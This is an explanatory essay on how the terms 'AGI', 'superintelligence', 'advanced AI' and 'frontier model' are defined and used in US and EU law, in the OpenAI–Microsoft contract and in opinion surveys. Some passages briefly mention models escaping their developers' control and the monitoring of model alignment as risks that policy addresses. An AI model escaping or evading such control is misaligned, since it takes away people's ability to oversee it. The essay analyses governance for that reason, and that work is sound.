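The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the US Code already calls artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15. As Business Today explains, that means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The order doesn't say that a superintelligence in the researchers' sense exists. In federal documents, the term that was once the most demanding of the common ones is now one of the least demanding, since even spam filters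 and programs that suggest films fit the definition.

This definition may be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one for Congress to enact. The proposal had to reflect the capabilities the order describes, such as amplifying human ingenuity, and assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, stresses that only Congress can change the statute and adds that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public.

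A new definition could be too narrow or too broad. If it covered only systems with the remarkable abilities that the order praises, and Congress put it into existing laws, those laws might stop applying to ordinary AI. A definition that kept the present scope would permanently classify spam filters as "super intelligence".

### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to Arnold & Porter, the accord has four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it too, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes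 any problems.

These commitments are voluntary, though Arnold & Porter thinks they could influence what courts, insurers and customers come to expect, even of companies that did not sign. The accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it calls on every company that trains and deploys "frontier models" to adopt the four layers. A company would therefore look to the word "frontier" to tell whether the accord is meant for it. The title's "Super Intelligence" is too broad for that purpose, because under the order published the same day it covers even companies that make spam filters.

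### From federal documents to everyone else

The renaming continued through the autumn. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary. On 20 October, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that a cable had extended the new wording to the State Department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

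Trump also tried to change how other people speak. In a post on 8 October, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He named no penalty, and the order places no duties on private companies or individuals. On 27 October, he asked when the *Wall Street Journal* would adopt the new name and promised to ban the old one from "all relevant documents, and everything else", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

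On 28 November, the day the new legal definition was due, Trump wrote that the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. The SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the words in their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

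Such a rule would affect warnings as well as advertising. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that "advanced AI systems" could endanger humanity. If the company had to write "advanced SI systems", it would need another term for a system far beyond human ability.

Not all of the industry has followed Trump. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that he and Zuckerberg have used the term on calls with investors, while Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have kept "AI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, called the grander name "just marketing" that suits developers. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics, thought it exaggerated what current AI can do and doubted it would last.

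### Warnings and bans after the renaming

Tom's Guide asks what readers should make of a government report on the risks of "super intelligence". The report could be about ChatGPT, about agents that act on a user's behalf or about a hypothetical system cleverer than any human. Other sentences become just as uncertain:

| Sentence | In the researchers' sense | In the sense of the September order |
|---|---|---|
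| "Super intelligence could end humanity." | A future system far beyond human ability could do it. | Some AI system could do it, perhaps one already on sale. |
| "The United States leads the world in super intelligence." | An American company has built a system that far exceeds people, or is closest to building one. | The United States has the strongest AI industry. |
| "Super intelligence has already saved lives." | A system far beyond human ability exists and doctors use it. | Some medical software works well. |
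| "Congress should ban super intelligence." | Nobody may build the future system, and existing products can stay. | Spam filters and medical software become illegal. |

The ambiguity lets opponents of a ban make the ban sound like a plan to abolish useful software. It can also make warnings sound foolish, because someone who has heard officials describe a forgetful chatbot as superintelligence may wonder why anybody expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

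Talking Points Memo argues that the new name makes the danger seem normal. It says that once officials and large technology companies treat superintelligence as something America should lead in building, people stop asking whether to build it and ask how to win the race. This is plausible, but the article offers no evidence that the name has changed anyone's mind. Trump already opposed slowing AI down before he renamed it, and a frightened public might find the new name more alarming, since "super" makes ordinary software sound more powerful than it is.

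A law could avoid the problem by defining the word itself, because the order doesn't override statutes. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence" after the midterm elections in November, and a bill for such a ban could state which systems it covered. The Statement on Superintelligence also still makes sense to anyone who reads its preamble. The renaming does more harm to slogans, headlines and speeches, which rarely include a definition. Trump's "super intelligence" and Bostrom's "superintelligence" differ only by a space, so they sound the same when spoken.

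Diplomats may have the most trouble with the term. At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. If American officials used it to report that they had lost control of a "super intelligence", their Chinese counterparts would have to ask what kind of system it was before they could tell how worried to be.

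## Which terms do laws, contracts and official reports use, and with what effect?

Definitions matter more in rules than in essays or diplomatic talks, because the wording of a rule determines who has to act, what they have to do and when. If a legislature defines AGI too broadly, businesses may have to pay for unnecessary tests, and if it defines AGI too narrowly, a dangerous project may go ahead without any tests.

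*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes between using a definition in a statute to clarify what lawmakers meant and using it to give people rights or duties. Lawmakers often broaden or narrow a word's ordinary meaning for these purposes. For example, a law on frontier models could extend the term to include altered copies of a model, or narrow it to exclude weather-forecasting models.

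### Schuett's six criteria

Legal scholars had long complained that definitions of AI were too broad or too vague, but they rarely explained where the standards they were applying came from. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) traced six such standards to EU and US law and to good legislative practice.

| Criterion | What a good definition does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | It leaves out cases that don't need regulation, given the rule's purpose | Proportionality: EU action may go no further than its aims require |
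| Not under-inclusive | It includes every case that the rule should cover | Effectiveness: a rule should achieve its aims |
| Precise | It lets people determine clearly whether a case qualifies | Legal certainty in the EU, the vagueness doctrine in the US |
| Understandable | It follows the natural use of language, so that people without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Legal certainty and the vagueness doctrine |
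| Practicable | It lets people decide a case with little effort, from information they typically have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | It still works after technical progress | Good legislative practice |

A law that fails some of these tests can lose its legal force. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.

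Schuett then applied the criteria to existing definitions of "AI" and found that they clearly met only one, flexibility. They cover harmless game-playing programs. Some also miss dangerous systems, because they define AI as something that achieves its goals, which excludes a self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians.

Courts apply vague words all the time, but Schuett argues that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is close to the extreme. Leaving the word to the courts would also only shift the task to judges, who would need to develop a workable definition case by case. He concedes that lawyers trained in common law, as in England and most of the United States, may be more comfortable with that than he is.

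He proposes starting from the risk and defining its causes, which may be a technical method, a use or a capability. A rule can combine them, as in his example of "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". He rated capability definitions as precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, though they still include some systems they shouldn't and miss some they should. For example, a definition based on the ability to move objects would cover both vending machines and industrial robots, but only the robots are likely to injure someone seriously.

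Those good ratings may not carry over to catastrophic risks. Schuett used capabilities that are easy to check, such as whether a system makes decisions without a human. Whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon is much harder to check.

Schuett also considered rules for AGI, but doubted that anyone could define its generality precisely enough. He suggested instead regulating capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition is too broad, because it would cover a chess program that improves by playing against itself.

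Later writers have added to the list. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* mentions clarity in advance, meaning that a developer can tell before releasing a model, or ideally before building it, whether a rule will apply. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) asks that each part of a definition match something that officials can observe or find in documents. It also recommends examples, explicit exceptions, and wording that fits the vocabulary of other countries. The EU brought its definition of an AI system into line with the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By contrast, the American order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" kept the existing legal definition, so it did not change whom any statute binds.

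### When the wording misses the danger

Lawmakers usually can't directly regulate what they fear, so they regulate something easier to identify and hope that the two occur together. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where they don't, because lawmakers misunderstood the technology or the technology changed. Everyone can then obey the law without achieving its purpose.

In the 1990s, the American government had to keep updating its export limits on "high-performance computers". According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the limits did less and less to stop adversaries from getting the computing power they needed, and may even have harmed national security by holding back American manufacturers.

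The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s failed in another way. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they prohibited placing such weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send a nuclear warhead into space and bring it down before it had circled the Earth, so that, strictly speaking, it was never in orbit. The drafters had chosen the wrong property, so regularly updating a number would not have helped.

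If engineers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, a computing-power threshold in an AI rule will start to miss dangerous models that it would once have caught, even if nobody tries to evade it. A developer could also deliberately stop just short of the threshold.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments can intervene easily while a technology is new but don't yet know what it will do. Once they know, the technology is so established that changing it is expensive. Lawmakers who name AGI in a statute today risk choosing the wrong word, but they may act too late if they wait for agreement on its meaning.

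### "General-purpose", "frontier" and "advanced" in current rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't use "AGI" or "superintelligence" to decide which companies have duties. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer has further duties, including testing the model and reducing its risks.

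Under the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. That definition would be hard to apply alone, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that its model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change it.

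This is a sensible defence against a poorly chosen number, because the number only starts an inquiry, and an official who thinks it excludes a dangerous model can still act. But the provisions cover only general models, so a program that only designs toxins would fall outside them, even if it could help to kill many people.

Schuett made a similar point about the Commission's first proposal, from 2021, in a revision of his paper. He called its definition of AI an "empty shell", presumably kept for communication, because the annexes on techniques and high-risk uses determined which systems the law covered. The term "general-purpose AI" has more legal effect than that in the final Act, but a developer who wants to know whether the strictest duties apply will probably check the numerical threshold first.

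California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 instead uses the term "frontier model", which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Act places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses the term "frontier model".

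California defines a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it, so a model keeps the label even after better ones overtake it. A dangerous model therefore still counts as "frontier" after the public has access to it. However, the group of frontier models will keep growing and may one day include models that everybody regards as ordinary.

California law also sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk" than most writers do. It defines the term as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over a billion dollars of damage, through one of several listed routes. These include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control. In California policy debates, "catastrophic risk" could therefore mean a disaster thousands of times smaller than the pandemics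 that researchers worry about.

"Advanced AI" appears mainly in documents that don't provide for fines. In 2023, the G7 governments agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing "advanced AI systems" under the Hiroshima Process. The term includes the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems, but the documents set no threshold. The lack of a threshold helped make the code broad enough for seven governments and many kinds of company. It also means that a company accused of ignoring the code can argue that its system isn't advanced enough to be covered.

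The US Congress has used "AGI" and "superintelligence" mostly to tell officials what to study. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose work includes technologies that could lead to AGI. A Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing programme that would also examine whether AI could reach "artificial superintelligence". But the bill would require developers to take part if they develop "advanced artificial intelligence systems", which it defines by the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California's law.

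### The International AI Safety Report

In 2023, governments commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The interim edition of May 2024 was called the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. By January 2025 the main title had become *International AI Safety Report*, with the old title as the subtitle. The second full edition, published in 2026, was the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

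Dropping "advanced AI" from the title changed the report's subject little. The interim edition already covered only general-purpose AI, on the grounds that this kind of AI had advanced especially quickly, and the later editions kept that subject. Carvão and colleagues accordingly describe the report as an assessment of risks from "general-purpose AI systems".

The choice suits a review of evidence because researchers can test existing general-purpose models. A report on AGI would first have had to decide whether there was any AGI to test, and much of it would have been forecasts. The chosen term can also cover both the models of 2024 and later ones, though it fits less well with specialised tools for designing proteins or toxins, which are relevant to the same risks.

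Readers can lose the distinction when someone else cites the report. In one paragraph, Carvão and colleagues mention threats from "advanced AI systems", the report's findings on general-purpose AI, academic reviews of the risks of "artificial general intelligence", and a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from "AI". All of these are relevant to catastrophe, but a legislator reading quickly might assume that the evidence about today's models and the warnings about AGI concern the same systems.

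### The AGI clause

For several years, the most valuable legal use of "AGI" was in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from that announcement to its end. Microsoft could sell what OpenAI built before AGI, but had no rights to AGI. In principle, this prevented an ordinary company from controlling a technology that might transform the world.

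In late 2023, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had made the board of its nonprofit parent responsible for deciding when AGI had arrived. The board then had six members, including Altman and two other leaders of the company. They were to use the definition in OpenAI's charter, which leaves a great deal to judgement. Anthony Casey, a law professor, told VentureBeat that giving a board such a specific decision was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle. He did foresee a possible "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

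Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said that arguing over the size or diversity of the board was a distraction that would "de facto legitimize the claims that AGI is possible". But Microsoft could not ignore the question, because under the contract it could have lost valuable rights if the board had announced that AGI had been achieved, even if Hickok disagreed.

The companies then agreed on a criterion that was easier to measure. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. Summaries of that report differ. The one Willison quotes mentions only the ability to generate the profits, while The Decoder describes them as added to the requirement that AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

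A sum of money is more precise than "most economically valuable work", though people could still disagree about whether a system had the *ability* to earn it. Such a threshold also suits business partners who mainly want to know when one of them has earned enough. It would be no better than the charter's measure as a guide to danger, since a safe product that sold extremely well would come close to counting as AGI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could have been many years away even if its models improved rapidly.

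The two sides also had financial reasons to prefer different answers. OpenAI would be free of some of its obligations if AGI arrived early, while Microsoft gained from every year without it. According to OODA Loop's summary of press reports, OpenAI's executives believed in 2025 that they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Both sides may have been sincere, but nobody could have used the definition to tell which was right.

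The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which investors buy to share the cost of events such as hurricanes. Sellers of these bonds learned that vague terms lead to disputes when large sums are at stake. Some of the bonds now pay out when a measured quantity, such as wind speed at a particular place, passes a figure in the contract. This settles disputes quickly, but a storm can destroy a city without reaching that figure, much as a dangerous model can fall below a compute threshold.

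In October 2025, the companies tried a different solution. Under the new agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the panel or on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offering OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, would last until AGI.
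- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
- The two companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI.

The agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose, because its rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, limits on computing power would apply. This second kind of threshold had to be a quantity that engineers could calculate.

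A panel takes the decision away from the people who profit from it, which is an improvement on a board that included OpenAI executives. But it doesn't supply a definition, so experts who disagree about whether Astra is AGI would still disagree on the panel, and the losing company might claim that the panel had applied the wrong standard. The Decoder pointed out that the situation was odd, because Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the deal.

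In February 2026, Microsoft published a joint statement saying that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The companies dropped both in the agreement that Microsoft announced on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel to declare AGI, and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce it.

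OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause as part of a wider bargain over who could sell what. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. The difficulty of defining AGI was probably part of the reason too, since dates and a cap are much easier for investors to understand.

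When OpenAI's president linked Astra to the creation of AGI in September 2026, the remark had no effect on the company's deal with Microsoft. If the October 2025 agreement had still been in force, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel and could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. Under the current terms, an announcement of AGI by OpenAI has no contractual effect.

### One duty to notify, drafted five ways

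The differences between the terms are easiest to see in a single rule. Imagine a legislature that wants early warning of any project that could produce an AI capable of killing thousands of people, through either misuse or loss of control. The rule says that a developer must notify the government 30 days before it begins to train a "covered system". Five drafts define a covered system as follows:

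1. **AGI:** AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks.
2. **Advanced AI:** AI substantially more capable than the systems in general use.
3. **Superintelligence:** AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains.
4. **Compute threshold:** an AI model whose training will use more than 10^26 operations.
5. **Capability threshold:** an AI model that will be able to help a novice make a weapon capable of killing thousands, or break into well-protected computer systems without human help.

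The ratings below, which use Schuett's criteria, are matters of judgement, as he said of his own. They apply only to a duty that begins before training.

| Criterion | AGI | Advanced AI | Superintelligence | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Not under-inclusive | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Precise | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
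| Understandable | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Practicable | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Flexible | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The AGI draft doesn't cover the toxin designer, and it might not cover a model like Astra if the developer decided that the model isn't AGI. Only cautious companies would notify the government, so the rule would mostly burden companies that were already careful. The draft could also cover a system that did ordinary office work as well as people but knew too little to help with a weapon.

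A reporting rule that used the term "advanced AI" would cover more of the dangerous projects, but it might also require a company to report a much better weather model. "Advanced" is also relative to existing models, so once models that can break into banks are in general use, a developer would not have to report a new one with the same ability.

The third draft covers nothing unnecessary, because any project that would actually produce a superintelligence deserves a notice. But developers would not have to give notice of a weaker system that could help to start a pandemic. The draft also requires developers to predict the outcome of research that nobody has done. A company might sincerely expect a modest improvement and get something far more capable.

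Developers can apply the compute threshold before they start because they have to reserve the chips. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second, and expects to use 40% of that speed in practice. The time it needs to reach the threshold is:

10^26 / (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The company has to send a notice if it plans to train for 200 days, but not if it plans to train for 100. An inspector could check whether a notice was required from the company's electricity bills and chip records, without knowing anything about intelligence.

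The threshold measures a project's size rather than its danger, so it might cover a giant model for generating films but would miss a small model for designing viruses. A company could also avoid the paperwork by stopping at 140 days. The threshold becomes less useful over time, for the same reason the old limit on high-performance computers did.

The capability threshold comes closest to describing what the legislature fears, and the public could easily understand it. It would miss dangers that the drafters hadn't thought of, but its main defect here is timing. A developer can't test a model before it exists, so it would have to guess the model's abilities from earlier and smaller models. A developer that avoided looking for dangerous abilities could truthfully say that it hadn't expected any.

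If the duty applied before release instead of before training, the fifth draft would be much more practical and probably the best of the five. A legislature could therefore use both thresholds, requiring one notice before training if a model will use a large amount of computing power, and another before release if tests find a dangerous capability. This is close to what Schuett meant by combining several elements, and it avoids relying on a single number.

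President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on their plans to train "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by their potential for serious harm, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Until officials set technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

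The lower threshold was meant to cover specialised tools that fell below the general one, although it would probably still have missed anything as small as the drug-design program from 2022. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left little time to see how well the two thresholds worked together.

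## Does the choice of term change what people believe and support?

Lawmakers considering a rule on AI want to know how soon dangerous systems might arrive and what voters would support. Survey answers to both questions vary a good deal with the wording, but it is harder to tell how much of the variation comes from the terms themselves. If one poll asks about "AGI" and another about "superhuman AI", the results may differ because one name sounds worse, because people picture different machines, or because opinion changed between the polls.

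An experiment could separate these explanations by asking randomly chosen groups the same questions with only the term changed. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on "advanced AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence", although some surveys happen to use different terms and experiments have varied other words.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The best-known forecasts come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. The research group AI Impacts runs the survey and so has a stake in its reputation. Its *FAQ* defends the method against what the group considers misunderstandings.

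Grace and colleagues asked about the same development in two ways. They asked some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

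These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job as well. Full automation should therefore come at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier, and not 69 years later. The gap isn't a fluke of one year either, because it has appeared in every round of the survey:

| Survey round | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
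|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2138 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away. The 2024 figures are from AI Impacts' latest update, published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that 1,580 researchers took part and only 10% of those invited replied. They answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were well over a year old at publication and did not take GPT-6 Astra into account. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

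Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the two questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about specific jobs first may well have led them to give later dates.

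Respondents may also have confused what machines could do with what employers would let them do, even though the instructions for both questions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues describe full automation in their RAND report as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's definition. If specialists can read the term that way, some respondents probably did too.

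### What the gap does to urgency

In 2023, the earlier date was 24 years away and the later one was 93. A minister who heard only the earlier date might expect to deal with the consequences during a normal career, while one who heard only the later date could leave them to future generations. Both could truthfully cite the largest survey of AI researchers, and so could a campaigner or lobbyist who chose whichever date suited them.

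The gap is much smaller for the dates with a 10% chance. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. These dates may matter more than the 50% dates for a possible catastrophe, since few people would wait until a disaster was as likely as not before preparing for it. A ten-year difference is still important, but it doesn't postpone an urgent problem to the next century.

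Neither date is a forecast of AGI as most people define it, because machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used a lower standard: machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. It called this "human-level machine intelligence", which shares the initials HLMI with the more demanding term.

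The dates also depend on how the researchers process the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Sarma and colleagues call the resulting year, 2047, the "median", but it isn't the date given by the middle respondent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

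Changing the question's format had a large effect even when the term stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the year in which the chance would reach a given percentage, and the other half gave the chance by a given year. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

Both forecasts have moved earlier since 2022, so the direction of change is more reliable than any single date. Sarma and colleagues found the same shift under several definitions and forecasting methods. They also warn against blaming every disagreement on definitions, because people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

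In war games described by Predd, Chessen and Smith in 2025, policy advice varied with the definition of AGI. This is plausible, since people who picture software that does office work would worry about unemployment, while people who picture a machine with its own goals would worry about keeping control of it. But players also react to the scenario and to one another, so war games can't isolate the effect of a term as a randomised experiment can.

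In a small survey from October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI about both AGI and superintelligence. Cybernews is a publication, so it benefits from results that attract readers. The survey's definitions of both terms were close to the usual ones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed and 5.9% said superintelligence did. It also reports that 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought the same of superintelligence.

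One would expect these differences if the researchers paid attention to the definitions, because superintelligence is harder to achieve, so they don't show that the names had any effect. With such a small sample, 5.9% is only about six people.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

One part of the 2023 survey came closer to an experiment on terms. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about the probability of human extinction, or of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

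| What would cause the disaster | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, and misuse is another. The event in the last question is therefore narrower than the one in the first and can't be more probable, yet it received the highest estimates. The 2022 survey found the same pattern in two much smaller groups.

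One possible explanation is that "inability to control" gives people a scenario to imagine. "Advanced AI systems" may also suggest more powerful machines than "AI advances" does. The experiment can't separate these effects, because both phrases changed at once. Grace and colleagues regard the answers as mostly consistent, and the means are closer together than the medians. Still, anyone who quotes a single "expert estimate" of the risk should also quote the question the experts were answering.

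The estimates can change even when the terms stay the same. The median answer to the broad question about AI advances had doubled to 10% by the end of 2024, according to Portfolio.

Members of the public may be even more sensitive to how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. An effect that large could easily outweigh any effect of choosing between "AGI" and "superintelligence".

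### What Americans expect and would ban

The Sentience Institute asked American adults in 2023 when three kinds of AI would arrive, without defining any of them. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both "human-level artificial intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence". The questions were part of its nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute has an interest in the subject, since it studies attitudes to AI that might be sentient and presents its results as encouraging for people who propose strong safety policies.

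Respondents probably weren't using "AGI" as researchers usually do, since they expected it three years before human-level AI. Many probably took "general" to mean that a program could do lots of different things, as ChatGPT already could. A reporter who wrote that Americans expected AI to match humans by 2025 would have mistakenly used the median for "AGI" instead of the one for human-level AI. The identical answers for human-level AI and superintelligence are harder to interpret. People may have expected one to lead quickly to the other, or they may have been guessing.

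Forecasters who do have definitions can also put the terms in an odd order. The Sentience Institute noticed that in December 2023, forecasts on the website Metaculus implied that superintelligence would arrive about four years before AGI, because the questions about superintelligence started from a much weaker version of AGI. Neither result is a good guide to when a dangerous system will arrive, but both show that people's answers may not follow the textbook order of the terms.

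In the AIMS survey, 63% supported banning the development of "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems "smarter than humans". The second proposal didn't mention AGI. The two policies differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives no sign that the term "AGI" raises or lowers support much when the question also says the system would be smarter than humans.

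Answers can also depend heavily on whether a question asks about support or opposition. In the same survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition. Those figures add up to 108%, so they can't both describe settled opinions. A difference of a few points between two polls that use different terms could easily come from a similar effect.

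Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that people who saw more risk in AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to favour regulation, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are associations in the AIMS data, so they don't prove that perceived risk or trust causes the support. They do suggest that perceived risk and trust might make a larger difference to support than a change of term would.

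### "Expert-level" and "superhuman"

The Future of Life Institute avoided both "AGI" and "superintelligence" in a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Respondents read that expert-level AI could pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. They read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

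More people objected to superhuman AI than to expert-level AI. For expert-level AI, 56% thought it should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI, the figure was 64%, including 30% who thought it should never be developed. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

The difference can't be attributed to the word "superhuman", because the descriptions differed in other ways too. The description of expert-level AI mentioned critics who warned of "significant risks", while the one of superhuman AI mentioned "extreme risks" and said that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take months or even weeks. Respondents also read the second description after considering the first system, so some may have objected more strongly simply because the pollsters were now describing something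 more powerful.

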